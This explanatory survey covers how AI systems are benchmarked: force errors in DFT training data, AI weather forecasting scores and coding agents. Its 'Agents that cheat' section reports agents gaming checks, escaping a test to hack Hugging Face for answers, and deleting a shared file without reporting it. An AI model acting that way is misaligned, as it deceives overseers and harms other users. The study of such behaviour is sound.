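Some apparent model errors are really errors in the DFT data. Nothing outside an isolated molecule pulls on it, so the forces on its atoms should add up to zero. Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?*, found that in several widely used datasets they often don't. The team recalculated the forces for 1,000 random snapshots from each of four datasets, using the same DFT method with stricter numerical settings. The typical difference was 1.7 meV/Å for SPICE, 4.8 for AIMNet2, 26.9 for Transition1x and 33.2 for part of ANI-1x. A few extreme cases caused most of the Transition1x difference, which was 4.0 without them.

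The best general-purpose models have force errors of about 10 meV/Å, so faults of this size can hide the difference between a good model and a mediocre one. If the errors of the model and the reference are independent, their squares add. On data with a reference error of 33.2 meV/Å, a model with a true error of 10 would have a measured error of √(10² + 33.2²), or 34.7. A model with twice the true error would have a measured error of 38.8, only 12% more. Kuryla and colleagues found suspiciously large net forces in 65% of the snapshots in one part of OMat24, a large materials dataset used to train ILMlip and other recent models.

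Benchmark builders can check the net force in their snapshots before they attribute errors to the models. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, a 2026 benchmark, did this for all 164,600 of its snapshots.

Even precise DFT calculations can disagree, because DFT is a family of approximations. In *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026), every model's test data differed from its training data in at least one part of the DFT method. The measured errors therefore include differences between methods as well as the models' own mistakes.

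Inconsistent methods can also damage the models. MPtrj, a dataset used to train many general-purpose potentials, applies an energy correction to metals such as iron and nickel, but only when oxygen or fluorine is present. Mannan and colleagues explain that a model must then fit two incompatible sets of energies, which creates false repulsion between atoms.

When a simulation disagrees with an experiment, the cause may therefore be the model, DFT or a run that was too short. Hänseroth and Dreßler attribute part of ILMlip's error for molten salts to its training data, which came from a DFT method known to underestimate the salts' density. A model that reproduced this method perfectly would underestimate the density too. Behler and colleagues write that, even in sophisticated simulations, general-purpose models often differ less from DFT than DFT does from experiment.

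Mannan and colleagues found a less favourable balance when they compared models and DFT with measurements for ten minerals. The average density error was 2.5% for DFT and 5.2% for the models, so DFT's error could explain only part of the models' mismatch with measurements. It explained even less of the mismatch in stiffness. For calcite's resistance to shearing, the models' error was 189% and DFT's was 2%. Ten minerals are too few to show which balance is more typical, and they call for a systematic comparison across many more materials.

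## Weather models: a field that had a shared benchmark early

Weather forecasters can check their predictions against new observations every day. Forecasting centres also had standard ways to score predictions before anyone trained a large neural network to make them. Developers of AI weather models therefore had a shared test and a strong competitor almost from the start, whereas developers of robot and virtual cell models had neither.

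AI weather models compete with physics-based forecasts. To make a physics-based forecast, a forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, then uses a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture across a global grid. Meteorologists usually regard the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best in the world. An AI model learns from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, without solving the equations. Most AI models make longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next input.

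### Common data and a demanding baseline

The first studies of AI forecasting were hard to compare. One team trained on real weather on a very coarse grid, another on output from simplified climate models, and a third on the northern hemisphere alone. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) set a common task. Its data came from ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a forecast model. Developers could train on data from 1979 to 2016, and the benchmark scored forecasts made three and five days ahead for 2017 and 2018.

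One of the two main quantities was temperature about 1.5 km up. The other was equivalent to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because a map of that height shows the large high- and low-pressure systems. The table gives typical errors in the height, converted to metres:

| Forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's weather continues | 95 | 105 |
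| Average for the week of the year | 83 | 83 |
| Simple neural network | 64 | 77 |
| ECMWF's model on a very coarse grid | 50 | 76 |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 16 | 34 |

If the team had compared the network only with the assumption that today's weather continues, they could have reported a third less error at three days. But the operational forecast's error was a quarter of the network's, which showed how much AI still had to improve. Another version of the network, which built up its forecast in six-hour steps, had an error of 159 metres at five days, worse than assuming that nothing would change.

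Progress sped up in 2022. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to finer grids and more quantities, and scored the new models on 2020 weather. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, had lower errors than ECMWF's main single forecast on many measures. These scores were similar to those the developers had published, so readers now had independent evidence for the developers' results.

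Several of the benchmark's makers had also worked on GraphCast or on NeuralGCM, another model in the comparison, so the evaluation was not fully independent. But the data and scoring code are public, and three of the makers worked at ECMWF, whose own forecast was being beaten.

ECMWF researchers also checked whether success on the benchmark would carry over to live forecasting, by starting Pangu-Weather from the data in ECMWF's live system instead of ERA5. ERA5 gives a model better starting conditions than a real forecaster has. For a forecast that starts at midnight, it uses observations from up to nine hours later, while the live system uses only the next three hours. GraphCast's developers had found that a difference of this kind could change the model's error by up to 5%. Rasp and colleagues scored versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast that started from the live system's data, and the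 results were very similar to those of the original versions.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the benchmark. The early models that used it worked on coarse grids and did not come close to the accuracy of physics-based forecasts. The models that came close were trained on much finer ERA5 data, which ECMWF had already made public. WeatherBench was cheaper to build than a virtual cell benchmark, because weather services had already paid for the observations and agreed on how to score forecasts.

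The reference answers were weakest for rain. ERA5's rainfall often differs greatly from what rain gauges measure, and in 2023 Rasp and colleagues called their rain scores a placeholder for something better. The *WeatherReal* benchmark (2024) uses measurements from weather stations instead. But some regions have very few stations, and one station may not represent the whole grid cell around it.

### A score that rewards blur

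WeatherBench's main score was the root mean square error (RMSE). Leaving out a correction for the smaller grid cells near the poles, the formula for N cells is

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (forecast − actual)² )

Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. Suppose a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the middle one of three neighbouring cells, so the actual rain is (0, 10, 0). Three forecasts would score as follows:

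| Forecast | Predicted rain (mm) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell off | (0, 0, 10) | 8.2 |
| No rain | (0, 0, 0) | 5.8 |
| Smeared storm | (0, 5, 5) | 4.1 |

The forecaster who predicted a storm of the right size in the cell next door gets the worst score because the displaced storm is penalized twice, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where none fell. The smeared forecast gets the best score, although neither cell received the 5 mm it predicted. It would not trigger a flood warning that required 8 mm in one cell.

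A model that is trained to minimise squared error learns to smear for the same reason. Several days ahead, it often can't tell which cell the storm will hit. If the middle and right-hand cells are equally likely, a sharp forecast for the middle cell has squared errors that add up to 0 half the time and 200 the other half, or 100 on average. For the smeared forecast they always add up to 50. More generally, if Y is the actual value and f is the forecast,

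E[(f − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (f − E[Y])²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when f is the average of all possible outcomes. Further ahead, more outcomes become possible and their average becomes smoother, until it looks like normal weather for the season.

The effect also appears without any AI. ECMWF runs an ensemble of 50 slightly different forecasts. In *WeatherBench 2*, the average of the 50 had a lower RMSE than the leading single-forecast AI models beyond three to six days, even though such an average is not a realistic state of the atmosphere. For rain, the benchmark uses SEEPS, a score that sorts forecasts into dry, light and heavy and penalises the wrong category. ECMWF's single, sharp forecast did best on SEEPS and the blurrier forecasts did worse, but the order was reversed on RMSE. In a case study of Hurricane Laura in 2020, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted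 the track fairly well but made the storm too weak.

One remedy is to ask for a range of outcomes and score the whole range. *WeatherBench 2* does this with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two outcomes drawn at random from the forecast, and Y is the actual value. The second term rewards forecasts that express uncertainty. In the storm example, a forecast of two equally likely scenarios, (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), has an average CRPS of 1.7, while the smeared forecast has 3.3, so a forecaster who is unsure where the storm will hit no longer gains by smearing the forecast.

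However, this score is calculated separately for each cell. A forecast that gives equal chances to rain in both cells, (0, 10, 10), and rain in neither, (0, 0, 0), also scores 1.7. Its total rainfall is either 20 mm or zero, while the actual total was 10 mm. That difference would matter to anyone managing a river that drains all three cells.

### Two years of simulated weather

Most AI weather models are meant for forecasts of up to about 15 days, but some researchers hope to use them to study climate, which requires much longer runs. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) tested nine models by running them for two simulated years from January 1, 2021. Nobody can predict a particular day's weather that far ahead, so the team checked whether the simulated weather stayed physically plausible.

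They used three measures. A model blows up when the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially over a 30-day window. It loses the seasons when, for at least 45 days, the strength of its largest patterns (those over 5,000 km across) differs from ERA5 by more than the whole range recorded for the date in 1990–2019. The third measure is the strength of patterns smaller than 250 km divided by their strength in ERA5. The weather is too blurry if this ratio is below 1 and has too much fine detail if it is above 1. They calculated the ratio for the last 30 days of a run or, if the model blew up, for the period before it did.

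The table gives the results for temperature near the ground:

| Model | Days until blow-up | Days until loss of seasons | Fine detail (1 = realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none in 730 | none in 730 | 0.8 |
| SFNO | none in 730 | none in 730 | 0.8 |
| DLESyM | none in 730 | none in 730 | 0.03 |
| Pangu-Weather | none in 730 | 181 | 0.7 |
| FuXi | 431 | 185 | about 2,000 |
| GraphCast | 360 | 228 | 3.7 |
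| GenCast | 76 | 96 | 1.0 |
| AIFS | 41 | 599 | 0.6 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 | about 900,000 |

Other quantities sometimes failed sooner. FuXi's wind near the ground blew up after 10 days. AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, could blow up after 41 days and still keep its seasons for 599 days, because the blow-up was local and the measure of seasons covers only very large patterns. DLESyM was stable but extremely blurry, partly because its grid, with a spacing of about 110 km, can barely represent patterns smaller than 250 km.

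Lehmann and colleagues trace the instability in GraphCast and AIFS to excess energy that appeared first in the smallest patterns and then spread to larger ones, much as small force errors can build up in a simulation of atoms. To test this explanation, they added random noise to the starting weather. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and went on to produce realistic weather, which Aurora did even when it started from a picture of a cat. In GraphCast, the disturbance grew exponentially.

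DLESyM doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because it quickly amplified the noise but never blew up. The team also trained small versions of Aurora, changing one design choice at a time, and almost all stayed stable. The team concluded that stability comes from a combination of factors, but didn't run the same experiment on the designs that had failed.

Producing a realistic seasonal cycle is also a limited achievement, because it may mainly show that a model has learned what the weather is usually like on each date. When the team gave Aurora the weather of January 1 but told it that the date was June 1, its forecast moved to June weather within days. Small versions of Aurora that received no date stayed stable but had no seasons.

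GraphCast's developers didn't design it to run for a year, so these failures don't make it a poor ten-day forecaster. They do show that a good short-range score is weak evidence about long runs. As the small versions of Aurora trained, their short-range error fell steadily, but it was only moderately correlated with how accurately they simulated the seasons. The starting date made little difference to the team's own results, but the team cites a test of NeuralGCM in which only 22 of 37 starting points led to a stable 40-year run.

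### Heatwaves two weeks ahead

Blur already matters within the range of an ordinary forecast, because health services need to know how hot a heatwave will get. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, July 2026) compared six AI models with three physics-based ones at forecasting temperatures 10 to 15 days ahead. The comparison used the periods around six extreme heat events, including the 2021 "heat dome" over the Pacific Northwest. None of the AI models had trained on data from after 2020.

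Over land worldwide, most of the models were no better than climatology, here the normal temperature for the place, date and time of day. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had a lower average RMSE, by 8.0% and 5.3%, and their forecasts were also the most heavily smoothed. After day 10, FuXi switches to a separate model trained for days 10 to 15. Its forecasts became abruptly blurrier between day 10 and day 11, which suggests that the second model had learned to lower its error by smoothing more.

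During the heat events, the gains over climatology were much larger. Across six cities, AIFS reduced the RMSE by an average of 41.5%, compared with 26.4% for ECMWF's physics-based model. But climatology was an easy baseline to beat here, because the researchers chose periods when temperatures were far from normal. Even assuming that the temperature at the start of the forecast would continue reduced it by 17.3%.

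A forecast can also be much more accurate than climatology and still miss all extreme heat. In the study, a temperature is extreme if it is at least two standard deviations above normal. Suppose the normal temperature is 30°C and the standard deviation is 3°C, so extreme heat starts at 36°C. If the temperature is 37°C throughout a heatwave, a forecast of 33°C is wrong by 4 degrees, while climatology is wrong by 7. The forecast's error is 43% lower, but a health service that relied on it would have had no warning because the forecast stayed below 36°C.

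The team therefore also measured recall, the share of actual extremes that a model predicted. AIFS had the best recall of the AI models, but worldwide it predicted only 17.7% of extremes 10 days ahead and 11.2% 15 days ahead. FuXi and ArchesWeather mostly predicted fewer than 10%, even though about 95% of their yes-or-no forecasts of extreme heat were correct. Extremes are so rare that a forecast that never predicts extreme heat would be correct about as often. ECMWF's physics-based model had better recall than any of the AI models. During the heat events, its recall 15 days ahead was comparable to AIFS's 10 days ahead.

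Recall is also flawed, because a model can raise it by predicting extreme heat too often. The American physics-based model had the highest recall, but it predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. The physics-based models still scored higher on a measure that corrects for lucky hits, though the gap between ECMWF's two models was smaller.

Decancq and colleagues left out AI models that produce ensembles, which might better estimate the risk of rare heat. They also scored the AI models against ERA5 and each physics-based model against its own estimate of the weather, a common practice that makes the comparison less exact.

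### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

A model meant for climate research has to work under conditions that differ from its training data. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (August 2026) tested this with an AI model of the ocean. Subel and Zanna trained the model on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate by CESM2, a conventional climate model. Then they ran it for a century or more with the sunlight, winds and surface heat from CESM2's simulation of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. They compared the results with the ocean in that CESM2 simulation, so the test shows how well the AI model can replace CESM2, but not whether CESM2 is right about the past.

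The AI model reproduced much of the change near the surface. In the tropical Pacific, its predicted change in the seasons had a correlation of 0.84 with CESM2's. But it generally underestimated the changes, and it missed the slow cooling of deeper water.

The two researchers also tested whether they could have used the usual score to pick the best version of the model. They trained the model four times, twice on each climate, and saved versions along the way. For each version, they measured the RMSE on held-out data from the training climate and how well the model responded to the other climate. If a lower error reliably meant a better response, the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. It ranged from about +0.1 to +0.9 in the Pacific and from −0.5 to +0.7 in the Atlantic.

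Subel and Zanna give little weight to the positive values because versions from the same training run are not independent. But versions with similar errors clearly differed in how well they responded. Late in training, both models trained on the preindustrial climate lost nearly all their skill at predicting the Atlantic's response. A developer who kept the version with the lowest error, as is common, could have unknowingly chosen one of these late versions.

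Few developers have a simulation of an ancient climate, but they may be able to use a change of season as an easier test. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, trained up to 200 small neural networks to estimate monthly rainfall from other weather data. They trained each network once on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that handled the change of season better also handled four decades of climate change better. The seasonal test uses real weather, but it can't include conditions that no season has yet produced.

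### Forecasts submitted before the answer exists

All these tests use past weather or existing simulations, so a developer could have seen the answers. In 2021, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) held a contest for forecasts three to six weeks ahead. According to WMO's *S2S AI Challenge*, five of the nine entries beat both climatology and a corrected ECMWF forecast. But *Learning to forecast* (2022) explains that the contest did not take place in real time, so the organisers had to prevent entrants from using what had already happened.

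In the AI Weather Quest, which ECMWF launched in 2025, teams forecast weather that hasn't happened yet. Under ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), they submit global forecasts every week for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, call this range notoriously difficult, because the current state of the atmosphere gives only limited information about weather that far ahead.

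For temperature, pressure and rain, teams divide each location's past weather into five equally common categories, such as coldest to warmest, and give a probability for each. The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up the squared differences between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the actual outcome. The leaderboard shows how much better this is than climatology, which gives every category 20%:

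skill = 1 − RPS of forecast / RPS of climatology

Suppose a team gives the five temperature categories, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%. If the week falls in the warmest category, the forecast's RPS is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.57. Climatology's is 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.20, so the skill is 0.53. If the week falls in the coldest category, the skill is −0.64. A team that exaggerates its confidence will therefore lose points over time. In the first Virtual Cell Challenge, by contrast, teams could raise their scores by exaggerating their predictions.

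Testing models on future weather rules out contamination, because no model can have trained on next month's weather. Teams also can't choose a year that suits their model, and they have to start their forecasts from the data available at the time, which removes the advantage of starting from ERA5. Since August 2026, ECMWF has published the forecasts as soon as the submission window closes, weeks before anyone knows the outcome.

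Later developers can also use the public record. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) compared ECMWF's own AI model for this range with six months of forecasts that the China Meteorological Administration had submitted from a model called FuXi-S2S. Nobody had to rerun FuXi-S2S for the comparison, so a wrong setting couldn't weaken its results by accident, as can happen with robot models.

In the first competitive season, autumn 2025, an entry called MicroDuet came first for all three quantities at both ranges. The winners' account, *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), reports that MicroDuet beat 34 teams, three ECMWF AI models and the corrected physics-based forecasts of six government agencies.

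A season has only 13 weekly rounds, however, and the weather in neighbouring weeks is often related. If 45 equally good teams each entered one model, the luckiest would typically finish about 2.2 standard errors above the average, and each team can enter three. MicroDuet's six first places make luck a less likely explanation for its win, but they are not independent, because temperature, pressure and rain in the same week affect each other. Results from several seasons would be stronger evidence.

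A high rank also doesn't show that AI can replace physics-based models. More than 45 teams took part in the first year, and ECMWF reported in its review that several of the successful entries used machine learning to correct physics-based forecasts. ECMWF plans to label each model on the leaderboard as data-driven, corrected or hybrid.

The organisers still have to trust teams to keep their promise to use only data available on the start date. Teams have four days to upload their forecasts, so a dishonest one could use newer observations. Teams must publish a summary of their method, but they don't have to share the model and can change it during a season. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which version earned a score, or to test that version on anything else.

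Live scoring doesn't solve the problem of extremes either. The warmest of the five categories covers everything from a fairly warm week to a record heatwave, so a team gets the same score for predicting either. In November 2026, the Quest added forecasts of the number of days with tropical storms, which is closer to what emergency planners need. Live scoring is impractical for climate models, because a simulation of the 2080s can't be checked against the weather for more than half a century.

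## Autonomous agents: what weeks of use and expert review add to a pass rate

An autonomous agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it ends the task or runs out of time. Coding agents write and repair software this way. Like AI weather models, they had a shared benchmark early. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual weather, but coding benchmarks usually rely on automatic tests, which check only part of what programmers want from code.

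### Devin's launch and a month of use

The start-up Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented it as a skilled teammate that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions. It showed Devin building a website, fixing bugs and doing a job from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The post had one result that outsiders could compare with other systems. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a sample from SWE-bench, while the best earlier system had resolved 1.96%. Most readers couldn't try Devin themselves because Cognition had a waiting list.

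Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explains where the number came from. SWE-bench has 2,294 issues from open-source Python projects, and to save time, Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of them, 570 issues. For each one, Devin received the text of the issue and a copy of the code, then worked without human help for up to 45 minutes. It resolved 79. Because the sample was random, Cognition couldn't pick issues that suited Devin, and the standard error of 1.4 percentage points is too small for luck to explain the lead. Cognition also published its harness and Devin's code edits, so outsiders could rerun the tests on the edits, but they couldn't rerun Devin itself.

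The two percentages were not measured under equal conditions. The earlier systems were language models that received some files and wrote a repair, while Devin could search the whole project, run the code and try again after an error. When testers told the earlier models exactly which files to edit, the best reached 4.80%. Cognition acknowledged that neither this result nor the unassisted one was strictly comparable with an agent's.

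SWE-bench also covers a narrow part of an engineer's work. For each issue, somebody has already described the problem, solved it and written tests for the solution. The agent never has to find out what a customer wants, point out that a request is impossible or write code that colleagues will still understand in a year. Even a high pass rate on these issues couldn't show that Devin was a software engineer.

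Ten months after the launch, a team at Answer.AI, a company that regularly tries out AI tools for programmers, published a more detailed account. Answer.AI's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) lists 20 tasks, most of them from the team's own work:

| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
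| Changing an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All tasks | 3 | 14 | 3 |

One success was a program that copied data from the note-taking app Notion into Google Sheets. Another was a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, which a team member requested entirely from his phone. The third was research on how to build a chat bot. Its sample code was partly wrong, but the team counted it as a success because they only wanted the general idea.

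These counts don't contradict Cognition's score. Three successes in 20 is 15%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5% to 36%. The agent failed all five changes to existing projects, the tasks most like SWE-bench, but an agent with a true success rate of 13.86% would fail five in a row almost half the time.

The review added a description of the failures. A team member asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway doesn't have. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. SWE-bench doesn't measure the time people lose on a failed attempt.

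The team also couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Tasks that resembled the early successes failed in unexpected ways. Knowing which tasks will work can determine whether an agent saves time. Suppose a job takes 90 minutes by hand. If the agent succeeds, the user spends 10 minutes on it, and if it fails, the user loses an hour before starting again by hand. With a 15% success rate, delegating every job takes an average of 129 minutes per job, which is longer than doing them all by hand. A user who knew in advance which 15% would succeed could delegate only those, and the average would fall to 78 minutes. Without that knowledge, the agent would need a success rate above 43% to save any time.

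Experience with a tool can change the verdict on it. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) is a first-hand account by someone who worked at the AI company Liquid AI. He at first found Devin disappointing, but the company kept its subscription. He had learned to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work, and to split a large function into smaller ones that were easier to test.

Coding agents have improved so much since then that neither review is a guide to current ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By July 2026, agents could run hundreds of machine-learning experiments over several days and fix most technical faults that came up.

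### What passing the tests leaves out

To score an attempt on SWE-bench Verified, the harness adds the agent's changes to the project and runs two sets of tests, which the research group Epoch AI calls Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests failed before the original programmer's repair and passed after it, so they check whether the agent fixed the problem. Pass-to-Pass tests passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the agent broke working code. An attempt succeeds only if every test passes. The pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks.

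A pass rate can mislead if the tests behind it are faulty. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were so strict that they rejected working solutions, and others checked too little to catch incomplete ones. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, but they don't necessarily cancel out. If 30% of tasks are broken, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, because the sound tasks account for only 70% of the total. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

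Even good tests leave out much of what matters to a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into the shared code. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable, has documentation and includes its own tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared whether changes pass the tests with whether they are fit to merge.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's attempts passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 attempts closely, and none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't correctly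 do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four attempts are very few. Even if half of all such code were ready to merge, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. METR's staff also weren't the maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

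The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

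After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their pass rates. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from untidy code to breaking something else or not fixing the problem.

The adjustment is also uncertain, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. With only 47 human changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human code could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A model's 34% acceptance rate would become 63% after adjustment at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. The main finding doesn't depend on the adjustment, because the gap is wider without it, at 35 points.

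METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
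| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths. The exact order in the last column therefore means little. But the maintainers' reasons for rejection also indicated that GPT-5's code quality was well below the Anthropic models', which the automatic tests couldn't detect.

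The study is limited evidence of what agents can do at their best. Each agent had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Open-ended research has no test suite, because nobody knows in advance what a good answer will look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions from two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the findings or looked them up. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

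One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues gave them six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit, their own computer and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The humans fixed a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

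Both reviewers nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poor, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could.

The agents' logs help explain the result. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five. Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their credit for the model unspent. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which did not recommend acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. A benchmark that scored only the engineering steps would have given them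 nearly full marks.

Two rejections out of two is a tiny sample, compatible at the usual 95% level with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. The detailed reviews and logs are stronger evidence. So is a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, which went wrong in similar ways. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the study's leaders, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, add in an essay for AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they did the research. They published the reviews, and they want to include researchers who disagree with them in future studies.

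Blind review would remove some of these biases but add other problems. Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also have an agent write many papers cheaply, then submit them all and announce only the acceptances.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. METR excluded some attempts from its 2025 study because the agent had found the human programmer's solution online. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to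 a cybersecurity evaluation.

On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. One part measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

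Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An ordinary pass rate would not show these differences and could even be higher for models that cheat more, since a successful cheat counts as a pass.

But the cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model with a rate of 8% might cheat in 8% of runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a company whose work resembles those two scenarios would see much more cheating than the average suggests. Because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, outsiders also have to trust its judgement of what counts as cheating.

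That judgement is difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but it would miss any others an agent found.

How often agents cheat also depends on their instructions and on what their teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When he told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating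 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that a team of the same agents will rarely cheat.

### Small errors in long runs

A coding task may take an agent hundreds of steps, and even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is

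pⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%. Two agents that perform almost identically on single steps can therefore differ greatly on a long task.

Real agents can do better than the formula implies because they can recover from errors. In one of Cognition's examples, Devin added a line of code that used an undefined variable, ran a test, saw the error and corrected the line. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps is again about 90%.

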